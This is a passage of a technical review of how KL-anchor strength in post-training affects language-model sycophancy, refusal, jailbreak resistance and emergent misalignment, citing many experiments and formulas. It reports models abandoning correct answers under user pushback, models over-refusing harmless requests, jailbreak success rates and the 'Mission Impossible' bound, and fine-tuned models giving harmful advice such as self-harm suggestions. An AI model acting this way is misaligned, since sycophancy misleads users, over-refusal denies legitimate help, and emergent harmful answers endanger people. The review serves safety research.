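If a correction returns a model to its reference level of sycophancy, its value depends on how low that level is. Perez, Ringer and colleagues (2022) reported the first prominent measurement in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*. They gave Anthropic's models a user's biography and opinion, then asked a question with two possible answers. Large pretrained models strongly favoured the user's view, and the amount of reinforcement learning made little difference.

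In *OpenAI base models are not sycophantic at any size* (2023), the blogger nostalgebraist reran the part of the test that covers opinions about language research, using OpenAI's base models. The model davinci agreed with the user about 54% of the time and davinci-002 about 53%, where 50% would be neutral. Changing the end of the prompt to match Anthropic's format moved these figures to only 57% and 53%. Using a different statistic did not explain the disagreement either. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023) found that Google's larger PaLM models were more sycophantic than its smaller ones, and that instruction tuning increased sycophancy in all of them.

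Part of the disagreement in this literature comes from treating two kinds of sycophancy as one. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 versions of open models from five families, ranging from base models to released ones. It compared deferring to a claim included with the question, such as "I think the answer is B", with backing down when a user objects to an answer the model has already given.

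Every base model deferred to suggested answers. Yao and colleagues measured deference as how far a suggestion shifted the log-odds between the model's own answer and the suggested one. Base models already ranked sources much as their released versions did, with a professor above a stranger who is usually wrong. But much of the shift has nothing to do with trust, since merely mentioning an option ("One of the listed options is B") had between half and all of the effect of a professor endorsing it. In base models, the user's own opinion added only about 1 to the log-odds beyond the effect of a mention, which multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

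The results were different when the user objected to an answer by saying "Are you sure? I don't think that's right". The three base models that could be tested abandoned at most 20% of their correct answers at nearly every level of confidence. The released models abandoned more than half of the correct answers in which they had low confidence, and between 6% and 52% of those in which they were most confident.

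Confidence gave most released models little protection against sycophancy once the user replied with an alternative answer. The s(1 − s) factor therefore has to be calculated from the conversation including the user's objection. A model that was 99% sure of its answer before the objection may be close to undecided afterwards, so a tilted reward can have a large effect.

Yao and colleagues use the distinction to reconcile the results of Perez and colleagues, who measured agreement with an opinion in the prompt, with later studies that found sycophancy growing in post-training. The distinction does not explain why Anthropic's and OpenAI's base models differed on the same test, but different pretraining data might. In *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, Huang and Cai (2026) followed 30 open model lineages through 741 checkpoints and found that models start yielding to users at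 different points depending on what they are trained on.

Researchers wrote the assistant's first verdict on a moral question, so that every checkpoint started from the same position, and then had the user disagree. They measured how much more often the model reversed its verdict after the user disagreed than after a neutral remark. In OLMo-3 7B, this difference rose from 0.24 to 0.59 within 2,000 training steps, when the developers introduced instruction-style data late in pretraining. In Apertus 8B, it stayed low until supervised fine-tuning, which raised it from 0.10 to 0.27. A recent base model may therefore have learned to defer to users from examples of assistants, even before any post-training.

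Post-training then raised average sycophancy in some models and lowered it in others, with a median change of 0.11 between base and released model. Huang and Cai tested how well an earlier checkpoint predicts which questions a released model yields on, beyond what its answers without pressure already predict. A score of 1 means perfect prediction. For six released models that share a base with others, the base scored at most 0.15, while the model's own checkpoint after preference training scored 0.85 or more. So a released model can be as sycophantic as its base on average without inheriting the base's particular lapses. The pattern of lapses carried over better in five OLMo-3 models trained by reinforcement learning directly from the base, where the base scored between 0.33 and 0.94 on a broader version of the measure.

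### What each stage of post-training adds

Most anchors hold a model to a supervised fine-tuned version, so sycophancy at that stage matters more in practice than in the raw base. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy in three open models with three tests. The first counts how often a model abandons a correct answer under increasingly forceful rebuttals. The second measures how often it agrees with the user's opinions, where 50% is neutral. The third counts advice that validates the user, avoids direct guidance or accepts a questionable premise.

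| Test | Model | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Released |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuttals | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| Rebuttals | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| Rebuttals | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Opinions | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| Opinions | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
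| Opinions | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
| Advice | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| Advice | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| Advice | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

Preference training raised the sycophancy score in only four of the nine comparisons, and by 4.2 points on average when it did. Before preference training, the fine-tuned models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy that the preference-trained models would show. An anchor to the fine-tuned model would preserve most of it. Anchoring to the raw base model might reduce sycophancy in advice, where the base scores are much lower, but it would probably not help with rebuttals, where the base models did worst. No one has tested either prediction by training a model.

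The high base scores on rebuttals seem to contradict Yao and colleagues' results, but the tests differ. Yang and colleagues used free-form answers and rebuttals that escalated to citing sources, while Yao and colleagues used one bare objection to a multiple-choice answer. Base models are also harder to grade because they produce more malformed text. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that much of the fine-tuning data came from other models that had been through preference training, so human preferences may still be an indirect cause.

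Preference training can make a model much more sycophantic. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, challenged models on 1,000 factual questions they had answered correctly. OLMo-3 7B abandoned its correct answer 12% of the time after supervised fine-tuning and 32% after DPO.

They traced most of the rise to pairs in which a large Qwen model wrote every preferred answer and a small one wrote every rejected answer. The large model was 22.5 times as sycophantic as the small one. Training on these pairs alone gave a sycophancy rate of 35%, and swapping the preferred and rejected answers lowered it to 0.6%. Across 15 models trained with different pairs of teachers, the log ratio of the teachers' sycophancy rates explained 76% of the variance in the student's rate.

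The training data did not visibly reward agreement. Preferred and rejected answers endorsed the user's stance about equally often, and when only one of them endorsed a false premise, it was the preferred answer just 10.6% of the time. This is evidence against raters' preference for agreement being the cause here. The covariance formula can still hold, because it takes the reward on each prompt as given, whatever the source of any tilt toward agreement. Only 11 examples in the dataset involved a user correcting a fact, so any such tilt in those conversations must have come from generalisation across shared weights, and inspecting the preference data for flattery would have missed it.

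### Varying the anchor directly

No published experiment appears to have measured sycophancy in a model trained at several values of β. The closest evidence comes from experiments that changed something else along with β.

Blank and colleagues also trained OLMo-3 with ORPO and SimPO, two preference methods that use no reference model. Both produced at least as much sycophancy as DPO, so DPO's anchor did not keep sycophancy far below the level of unanchored methods. This is weak evidence about β because the methods also differ from DPO in other ways. In another experiment, 24 models trained with a low β and a high learning rate were all less sycophantic than two trained on the same number of pairs with OLMo-3's usual settings. The weaker anchor may have reduced sycophancy, but the change in learning rate could also explain the difference.

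*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) varies β in DPO but measures confident factual errors, not sycophancy. Lowering β from 0.20 to 0.05 raised these errors by about 7%, from 1,595 to 1,701 on 22,267 questions, and made calibration slightly worse. Sycophancy may respond differently to the anchor, because a factual error need not depend on what the user believes.

A DPO sweep for sycophancy would also need to report the KL each run reached. β multiplies the gradient of the DPO loss, so lowering it shrinks the updates as well as weakening the anchor. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026) finds that at a fixed learning rate, a model trained with a very small β barely moves from the reference, and that the distance is greatest at an intermediate β. If sycophancy stayed low at the smallest β, it might be because the model learned very little.

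## Refusal and resistance to jailbreaks

A KL anchor to a safety-trained model protects the refusals that model has learned. If the anchor is a raw base model instead, it limits how much refusal training can increase refusals, and that limit depends partly on how often the base model already refuses.

### Refusal in base models

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) stated that base models do not refuse harmful requests. It also found that an internal signal linked to refusal in chat models already responds to harmful prompts in their base versions, so safety training seemed to repurpose an existing signal. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025), however, cited evidence that base models do refuse some harmful instructions. In *SafeEvo*, Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured how often base models refused questions from BeaverTails, a set of harmful questions.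 Llama-3-8B refused 48% of the time, Qwen-2.5-7B 35% and Mistral-7B 16%.

Yu and colleagues then searched each base model for a small group of neurons that could produce refusals on its own. They found groups containing under 1% of the neurons, and removing one such group cut the model's refusals on BeaverTails to zero. Removing the same number of random neurons had a much smaller effect in a second test. An anchor to a raw base model therefore preserves a weak form of refusal.

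A base model can also fail to help without refusing, for instance by continuing the text off topic, so a low rate of harmful answers does not always mean a high rate of refusal. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, measured harmful answers in twelve versions of OLMo 3 7B. For two sets of prompts, the table gives the share of final answers that a judge model found to give substantial help with a harmful request.

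| Version of OLMo 3 7B | SORRY-Bench | AILuminate |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 39.0% | 35.4% |
| Instruct, after supervised fine-tuning | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| Instruct, after reinforcement learning | 3.9% | 9.8% |
| Think (reasoning), after supervised fine-tuning | 8.9% | 13.8% |
| Think (reasoning), after reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 15.3% |

Supervised fine-tuning produced most of the safety improvement, and DPO then made both branches less safe. For an anchor meant to preserve safety, the supervised version of the Instruct model may be a better reference than the final version, unless its better safety result comes from also refusing harmless requests.

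OLMo 3 also reports runs that applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model, with no supervised stage and no KL penalty. On SORRY-Bench, the rate of harmful answers was 10.3% after training on instruction following and 55.7% after training on general tasks. The second rate is worse than the base model's. The runs differed in both data and reward, but they show that training without an anchor can make a model more or less safe.

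### Why the reference model matters

Suppose that on a harmful prompt all refusals earn one reward and all other answers earn another. At the optimum, training multiplies the reference model's odds of refusing by exp(gap/β), where the gap is the reward for refusing minus the reward for not refusing. The gap is 1 in the table's first three rows and −1 in the last, where refusing earns less than not refusing.

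| Reference model | Refusal before | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.2 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model like Mistral-7B | 16% | 34% | 58% | 96% | over 99% |
| Base model like Llama-3-8B | 48% | 72% | 87% | 99% | over 99% |
| Safety-trained model | 97% | 99% | over 99% | over 99% | over 99% |
| Safety-trained model, reward against refusing | 97% | 92% | 81% | 18% | under 1% |

After training with the same reward at β = 1, the first base model refuses only a third of harmful requests, while the safety-trained model refuses nearly all of them. Refusing every time requires a KL divergence from the base of at least log(1/0.156), or 1.9 nats, on each harmful prompt for the first model, compared with 0.03 nats for the safety-trained model. The last row shows the protective effect of a strong anchor, which disappears somewhere between β = 0.5 and β = 0.2.

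β had opposite effects on safety in two experiments with different reference models, as this calculation predicts. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) varied β during safety training. Below a certain KL, a smaller β produced models that earned a higher safety reward, even after later fine-tuning on another task. *Defending Against Harmful Supervision Hidden in Benign Samples* (2026) varied β while fine-tuning a model that was already safe. A larger β improved safety and slightly lowered the score on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics.

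Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, also link resistance to jailbreaks with larger shifts in the model's token probabilities during safety training. They argue that DPO doesn't shift these probabilities far enough for refusal. DPO scales the gradient from each pair of answers by σ(−βΔ), where Δ is how much training has increased the log-odds of the refusal over the harmful answer. This factor starts at 0.5 and falls to 0.01 when Δ reaches 4.6 if β = 1, or 46 if β = 0.1.

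DPO can also increase Δ by making the harmful answer less likely without making the refusal more likely, and the lost probability may go to harmful answers that are not in the training data. Zhao and colleagues therefore add supervised training on refusals, whose gradient does not shrink as Δ grows.

### The Safety Instincts sweep

The most detailed published sweep of β for jailbreak resistance comes from Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Instincts*. Their method, SIRL, gives instruction-tuned models further training with GRPO, and the starting model is also the reference. It needs no reward model and no labels, because the reward is the model's own confidence. At each token, the model's uncertainty is the entropy

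H = −Σ P(v) · log P(v),

where the sum runs over every possible next token v. Entropy is zero when the model is certain of the next token and grows as more tokens become plausible. The reward for an answer is minus the average entropy of its tokens.

This reward improves safety because the starting models are more confident when they refuse than when they comply. On 1,000 jailbreak attempts, safe answers from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had an average entropy of 0.48, compared with 1.16 for harmful ones. For three other models, the difference was 0.37 to 0.50. For each prompt, the model samples four answers, and training reinforces those with lower entropy than the group's average.

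Controls support this explanation. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct initially withstood 84.3% of jailbreak attempts. Rewarding high entropy lowered that rate to 72.1%, random rewards barely changed it, at 85.2%, and SIRL raised it to 99.1%. SIRL's reward doesn't depend on whether an answer is safe, so the method relies on earlier safety training. A raw base model that complied more confidently than it refused would learn to comply more often if trained this way.

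The table shows the results of the sweep. Its figures match the paper's main results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, so the first row adds that model's scores before training, which the results should approach as the anchor gets very strong. BBH tests difficult reasoning, and HumanEval tests programming.

| Anchor strength | Defence success rate | BBH | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model (β very large) | 84.3% | 70.9 | 59.1 |
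| β = 0.01 | 93.6% | – | – |
| β = 0.005 | 98.3% | 71.6 | 61.3 |
| β = 0.001 | 99.1% | 71.3 | 61.0 |
| β = 0.0001 | 99.7% | down 5.6 points | down 3.7 points |

Halving β from 0.01 to 0.005 added 4.7 points of defence success. Reducing it tenfold from 0.001 to 0.0001 added only 0.6 points and lowered general ability by several points. Shen and colleagues recommend values between 0.0005 and 0.005. Within that range, a developer can get nearly all of the safety gain without losing general ability.

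These values may not suit other training runs. If the entropy gap of 0.68 were a fixed reward, even β = 0.01, the strongest anchor tested, would hardly restrain the model, because the odds of a safe answer would be multiplied by more than 10²⁹ at the optimum. But the reward changes as the model grows more confident, and Shen and colleagues report results after only 30 training steps. The sweep therefore probably shows how far each model moved in a short run, and longer training at β = 0.01 might close much of the gap with the other runs.

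The test combined 100 harmful requests with 20 jailbreak methods, using attack prompts prepared in advance. Against attacks tailored to each trained model, SIRL's defence success rate at β = 0.001 ranged from 71% to 100% across models and attacks. Shen and colleagues did not repeat the β sweep with these tailored attacks, so the best β against them could be different.

### Over-refusal

Shen and colleagues did not use an over-refusal benchmark, but they observed that the model sometimes refused harmless questions late in training, as its accuracy on competition mathematics declined. They stopped training at 30 steps partly for that reason. They suggest that the accuracy losses at β = 0.0001 come from overfitting to refusals. The model may instead have lost some of its skill, and counting how many of its failed answers were refusals would help distinguish the two explanations.

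The defence success rate does not measure over-refusal, because a model that refused every request would score 100%. One scoring rule in "Safety Instincts" counts any answer that begins with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" as a successful defence.

The exact solution suggests how over-refusal might depend on β. Suppose refusing a harmful request correctly earns 1 more reward than complying, but refusing a harmless request that looks dangerous also earns 0.1 more. Suppose also that the reference model refuses 48% of the harmful requests and 3% of the harmless ones.

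| Anchor strength | Refusal of harmful requests | Refusal of harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model (β very large) | 48% | 3% |
| β = 0.5 | 87% | 4% |
| β = 0.2 | 99% | 5% |
| β = 0.1 | over 99% | 8% |
| β = 0.05 | over 99% | 19% |
| β = 0.02 | over 99% | 82% |

Weakening the anchor below β = 0.2 adds almost no useful refusals but steeply increases over-refusal. A small error in the reward is enough to cause this increase, because the model has little left to learn on harmful requests but its responses to harmless ones can still change a great deal.

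If the reward favours helpful answers to harmless requests, a weaker anchor reduces over-refusal instead. Latif and colleagues use such a reward in their safety training. Answers to harmless requests score from 0, for a refusal or an unusable answer, to 1, for a fully helpful one. For harmful requests the scale is reversed, and a refusal scores highest.

Published tests of both safety and over-refusal have varied settings other than β. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) trains a model to match a copy of itself that sees extra context, and compares different directions of the KL between the two. Switching to forward KL alone raised the share of harmful prompts the model handled safely from 84.6% to 88.2%, but also raised over-refusal from 6.4% to 10.3%. The paper attributes this to forward KL suppressing harmful answers more strongly,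 while reverse KL better preserves helpful ones.

*Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention* (2025) describes a similar trade-off. Standard safety training concentrates its changes in the first few tokens. The paper associates better safety with larger changes that extend beyond those tokens, but finds that the strength of the change needs adjusting to avoid over-refusal.

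The trade-off between safety and over-refusal also depends on which weights change. Yu and colleagues restricted safety training to the small group of neurons that already produced refusals in the base model. This reduced refusals of harmless requests by an average of 58% across three models and two training methods, compared with ordinary safety training, and also made the models safer.

No one appears to have published a sweep of β that measures refusal, over-refusal and jailbreak resistance on the same models. Such a sweep would show whether the β range recommended in "Safety Instincts" avoids over-refusal.

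### Conflicting results from DPO

Experiments with DPO have given mixed results on whether raising or lowering β improves safety. *Adversarial Preference Learning for Robust LLM Alignment* (2025) trains an attacking model and a defending model against each other, each with its own β. On Mistral-7B, the defender did best at β = 0.01, where a judge preferred its answers for harmlessness 83% of the time. In *Patching LLM Like Software* (2025), raising β from 0.1 to 0.3 halved the rate of toxic output from about 0.24 to 0.12, and raising it to 0.7 brought little further gain. Perplexity, which is higher for less fluent text, rose from 10.8 to 13.2 and then to above 14.

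A stronger anchor should have kept the text closer to the reference model, so the rising perplexity suggests that the models trained with a larger β moved further away. This fits the earlier finding that a DPO model moves furthest at an intermediate β. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* derives the peak by treating training as stopping once the gradient on a pair falls below a tolerance τ. The change in log-odds at that point is

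Δ = log( β/τ − 1 ) / β,

provided β is above 2τ, and it is largest when β is about 4.6τ. In a test on Qwen3-4B-Instruct, the KL per token was 0.83 nats at β = 0.002 and only 0.54 at β = 0.01.

A DPO run with a large β may therefore be safer because it learned more, despite its nominally stronger anchor. Adjusting the learning rate along with β would help separate the effect of the anchor from the effect of learning more.

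### Why harmful answers can stay within reach

Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024) argue in *Mission Impossible* that jailbreaks remain possible after safety training, partly because of the KL penalty. They divide each prompt into a concept (the topic of the request) and a query (the wording around it). An adversary can change the query but not the concept. For a harmful concept, the possible answers include harmful ones, safe ones such as refusals, and a few irrelevant ones.

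They first prove that a pretrained model that fits its training text well will also reproduce the harmful answers in that text, provided harmful topics are not too rare. For their conclusion about safety-trained models, they assume that the concept in a request alone determines which answers are possible, so rewording the request changes only their probabilities. They also assume that safety training keeps the model's answers meaningful without eliminating the harmful ones, and that the adversary can find wordings that shift the answer probabilities by up to some distance ε.

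A jailbreak succeeds in this theory if the total probability of harmful answers reaches a small threshold p. Su and colleagues prove that the adversary can find a successful prompt with a probability of at least

1 − γ · ( 1 − Φ( a + ε·√(n − 1) ) ),

where n is the number of possible answers and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The term a depends on h, the number of harmful answers:

a = ( h − 1 − (n − 1)·p ) / √( (n − 1)·p·(1 − p) ).

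The factor γ measures how much more densely safety training concentrates models in the safest region than an even spread over all possible answer distributions would. More harmful answers or a stronger adversary raise the bound, and a larger γ lowers it.

Suppose a concept has 1,001 possible answers, of which 51 are harmful, and the threshold is 5%. Then a is zero, and an adversary with ε = 0.05 makes Φ about 0.943. If γ is 1, the adversary's probability of success is at least 94%. This lower bound falls to 43% if γ is 10, and at 18 it is below zero and guarantees nothing. Su and colleagues do not estimate γ for a real model, and with so many possible answers it could be far larger than 18. The theorem therefore proves that jailbreaks are unavoidable only for models whose safety training has not concentrated them strongly enough on safe answers.

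Su and colleagues connect the theory to the anchor through the exact solution. If the reference model can give a harmful answer, the trained model can too, at every β above zero. But this is weak evidence that an adversary can obtain the answer. If the reference model refuses a prompt 48% of the time, the reward gap is 1 and β = 0.05, the trained model's chance of not refusing is about 2 in a billion. Neural language models also give some probability to every sequence of tokens, with or without an anchor. The more serious danger is that an adversary's prompt may differ from the training prompts, so the reward may have had little effect on the model's answers to it.

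### Changing the reference for harmful prompts

Su and colleagues propose a simple change to the KL term, which they call E-RLHF. On harmless prompts, the penalty stays the same. On a harmful prompt x, the trained model still sees x, but the reference model sees a safer version x′, and the penalty becomes

β · KL( p(y | x) ‖ q(y | x′) ).

The prompt x′ is x with an added sentence such as "Please ensure your response adheres to community guidelines and ethical standards". The optimum has the same form as before, with q(y | x′) in place of q(y | x), so the anchor now pulls the model towards the answers the reference model gives after a safety reminder.

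The reminder helps most when the anchor is strong. If it raises the reference model's refusal rate from 48% to 80%, it multiplies the trained model's odds of refusal by 4.3 at every β. To have the same effect, the reward for refusing would have to rise by 1.5 at β = 1, but by only 0.15 at β = 0.1.

Su and colleagues tested E-DPO, the DPO version of the change, with a supervised fine-tuned model as the reference. They used GPT-3.5-Turbo to identify the harmful prompts in the training data. The table gives average defence success rates over direct requests and ten kinds of jailbreak, and scores out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test of general helpfulness.

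| Model | HarmBench | AdvBench | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuned reference | 55.5% | 59.9% | 6.3 |
| Ordinary DPO | 58.0% | 71.6% | 6.8 |
| E-DPO | 63.1% | 79.1% | 6.6 |

E-DPO improved both defence averages with a slight loss of helpfulness. The choice of reminder mattered, as the weakest of the four tested gave 58.1% on HarmBench and 71.0% on AdvBench, practically the same as ordinary DPO. Adding the reminders to harmless prompts as well brought seven of the eight averages below those of ordinary DPO, so the method needs a reliable way to identify harmful prompts. MT-Bench is a poor test for over-refusal because few of its questions look dangerous.

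### Assumptions that newer training may break

Newer methods most directly challenge the assumption that safety training leaves harmful answers in place. Besides training refusals, Zhao and colleagues lower the probability of harmful answers with a loss that compares this probability with the reference model's. If r is the trained model's probability divided by the reference model's, the push against a harmful answer is proportional to r^β / (1 + r^β). When the answer is a million times rarer than in the reference model, the push has fallen to 40% of its initial strength at β = 0.1, but to almost nothing at β = 1. A weak anchor (small β) therefore lets this training suppress harmful answers much further, though never to exactly zero.

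SIRL challenges the theory in another way, by concentrating probability on confident refusals. If this carries over to unfamiliar prompts, γ becomes large and the bound guarantees nothing. Adversarial training instead aims to reduce ε, the distance an attacker can move the model. Neither approach has removed the risk. SIRL's defence success rate fell as low as 71% against tailored attacks.

A theory in which a prompt leads straight to an answer leaves out reasoning, which can change how often a model refuses. Latif and colleagues found that turning on reasoning in small Qwen3 models, without changing the weights, raised the share of harmful answers at all four sizes, from 31.7% to 40.8% at 1.7 billion parameters and from 18.3% to 20.0% at 8 billion. The increases were statistically significant for the three smaller models. An anchor applied only with reasoning turned off may therefore not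 preserve refusals when reasoning is on.

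## Keeping an aligned model aligned during later fine-tuning

Developers and their customers often keep fine-tuning a model after its safety training, for instance to make it better at law or programming. The safety-trained model is then the natural reference for a KL anchor, because the new training can damage the model's behaviour well beyond the subject of the new data.

### Emergent misalignment

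In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned chat models on code with hidden security flaws. The models also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, such as suggesting self-harm in reply to an everyday question. Broad harmful behaviour after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples is called emergent misalignment. Researchers have since produced it by fine-tuning on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and even unpopular aesthetic preferences. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, note that experts in a survey failed to predict the effect.

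The effect varies widely between models and datasets. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, although other researchers have produced it in models with as few as 0.5 billion parameters. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that a difference in response length between the datasets mostly explained why a handful of good examples seemed to reverse the misalignment almost at once. Comparing defences on the same model and data is therefore safer than comparing rates of misalignment across papers.

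One explanation for misalignment after narrow fine-tuning is that the new training makes the model forget its safety training, so that older patterns from pretraining return. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) tested part of this idea by comparing misaligned models with the pretrained model question by question. On large sets of questions, their harmlessness scores correlated at only about 0.3 on average with the pretrained model's, and the typical score usually differed too. Forgetting may contribute, but narrow fine-tuning does not simply return a model to its pretrained state.

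### Five defences compared

The most direct test of a KL anchor against emergent misalignment comes from Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on four sets of subtly harmful answers about code, law, medicine and security, each with 5,400 examples. They then asked the models general questions, and GPT-4o-mini scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence.

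They compared five defences. The KL penalty used β = 0.1, with the original instruction-tuned model as the reference, and was computed only on the training examples. LDIFS penalised changes in the model's internal activations. Persona steering added a direction associated with "evil" answers to the activations during training, so that training would push the weights less in that direction, and removed it afterwards. Inoculation prompting worked similarly, using a system prompt that told the model it was evil. Interleaving mixed ordinary helpful answers into the training data, chosen at random or by a method described below.

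The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers from the 7-billion-parameter model after training on the legal or medical data, both for general questions and for questions from the same field as the training data.

| Defence | Legal data, general questions | Legal data, legal questions | Medical data, general questions | Medical data, medical questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.29 | 22.73 | 19.75 | 51.73 |
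| KL penalty, β = 0.1 | 2.21 | 8.73 | 1.58 | 35.77 |
| LDIFS | 26.75 | 22.03 | 20.21 | 51.27 |
| Persona steering | 1.00 | 3.93 | 0.17 | 29.67 |
| Inoculation prompting | 16.46 | 18.07 | 9.75 | 52.47 |
| Random safety data, 5% added | 2.33 | 21.20 | 4.42 | 52.00 |
| Selected safety data, 5% added | 0.79 | 21.73 | 1.48 | 52.35 |

A good defence should keep the rate of misaligned answers low on general questions but high on questions from the training field. Bad legal advice is undesirable in practice, but is used here to measure whether the model can still learn from a customer's data. The KL penalty removed more than 90% of the misalignment on general questions, but it also prevented much of this learning. On the legal data, it also gave the fewest incoherent answers to general questions, 2.25% compared with 22.67% without a defence.

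The larger model was more vulnerable. The penalty again helped, cutting the rate of misaligned answers to general questions from 40.83% to 5.83% for the model trained on the legal data and from 35.42% to 2.50% for the one trained on the medical data. The medical model's 2.50% was lower than the 7.89% reached with the selected safety data, but the penalty also cut misaligned medical answers from 64.33% to 37.67%, while the selected data left them at 59.20%. Adding ten times as much selected data lowered the general rates to 0.25% for legal and 0.42% for medical.

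Since the penalty never covered the general questions, it could affect them only through the shared weights. If it worked just by slowing the learning of bad advice, both rates should fall together. A sweep of β on the smaller model shows a more favourable pattern on the medical data than on the legal data:

| Anchor strength | Legal data, general questions | Legal data, legal questions | Medical data, general questions | Medical data, medical questions |
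|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0 | 25.29 | 22.73 | 19.75 | 51.73 |
| β = 0.01 | 23.50 | 22.10 | 15.38 | 53.43 |
| β = 0.03 | 18.38 | 19.57 | 10.25 | 52.53 |
| β = 0.1 | 2.96 | 9.20 | 1.58 | 35.77 |
| β = 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.63 | 0.00 | 6.60 |
| β = 1 | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.79 |

With the medical data, β = 0.03 halved the misalignment on general questions without reducing what the model learned about medicine. Removing nearly all of the misalignment required β = 0.1, which also reduced the learning by about a third. With the code data, β = 0.03 lowered the rate of misalignment on general questions from 4.01% to 0.54% and hardly changed the rate of insecure code. A moderate anchor can therefore suppress general misalignment more than it suppresses what the fine-tuning data teaches directly, but the best strength depends on the data.

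Each figure comes from a single run. The legal result at β = 0.1 is 2.21% in the main comparison and 2.96% in the sweep, which suggests that differences of a percentage point or less mean little.

### What the penalty costs on harmless tasks

Kaczér and colleagues tested whether the defences also block legitimate learning. They built a synthetic arithmetic test, OpSwap, in which the signs have their usual meanings in tier 0. In tier 1 the signs for addition and multiplication trade places, so 4 + 2 equals 8, and in tier 3 all four signs change meaning. They also used FoQA, a set of reading questions in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers. The table gives the percentage of answers that the 7-billion-parameter model got exactly right.

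| Training | OpSwap tier 0 | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 | Faroese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.82 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 37.00 | 30.00 | 34.30 | 37.68 | 41.60 |
| With KL penalty, β = 0.1 | 48.20 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 44.55 |
| With selected safety data | 37.10 | 36.14 | 32.50 | 38.45 | 40.30 |

With the penalty, the model learned nothing measurable about the swapped operators, but it did slightly better on Faroese and normal arithmetic than it did with ordinary fine-tuning. The Faroese gain comes from a single run with the penalty, but it is probably more than noise, since five repeats of ordinary fine-tuning had a standard deviation of only 0.71 points.

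The mathematics of supervised fine-tuning suggests why the two tasks came out so differently. The loss on a target token is −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives it. Unlike a fixed reward, this loss pulls harder the less probable the token is. Suppose the training examples always have the same token at some position, and the reference model gives that token probability q. Minimising −log p + β · KL, with reverse KL, gives

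log( p/(1 − p) ) = log( q/(1 − q) ) + 1/(β·p).

The table shows the solution for three values of q.

| Reference model's probability | β = 0.1 | β = 0.3 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | over 99% | 85% | 48% |
| 1% | over 99% | 64% | 28% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 69% | 26% | 9% |

At β = 0.1, the anchor hardly affects tokens that are unlikely under the reference model, but it holds back those that are practically impossible, such as an 8 after "4 + 2 =". If an answer needs ten such tokens, each with a 69% chance, the whole answer is right about 2% of the time. The Faroese answers are passages from a text in the prompt, so the reference model may already give their words a reasonable probability.

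This calculation lets each probability move freely, and a short training run could fall well below the optimum. Still, the calculation fits the results better than the idea that an anchor blocks everything unfamiliar. It also means a β from supervised fine-tuning does not translate directly to reinforcement learning, where the reward for an answer does not grow as the answer becomes rarer.

In a smaller experiment with reinforcement learning, Kaczér and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with GRPO on GSM8K, a school mathematics test. Accuracy rose from 66.33% to 90.66% without a KL penalty, and to 87.66% with a penalty of β = 0.1. That 3-point difference is about as large as the spread between random seeds. Stronger penalties clearly hurt, with accuracy at 78.3% for β = 0.3 and 61.3% for β = 1, which is below the untrained model. Persona steering was very effective against emergent misalignment,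 but here it reduced accuracy to 38.33% at the strength used in the other tests.

### Why selected safety data did better

Taking all the tests together, Kaczér and colleagues conclude that adding selected safety data is the best defence. To choose the data, they took a large set of ordinary instructions and answers and measured how surprising each answer was to an aligned model and to several deliberately misaligned ones. Each example's score is

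( L_mis − L_aligned ) / ( L_aligned + ε ),

where L is the average of −log p per token, L_mis is its mean over the misaligned models, and the small constant ε keeps very easy answers from dominating. A high score means that becoming misaligned would make the answer much less probable.

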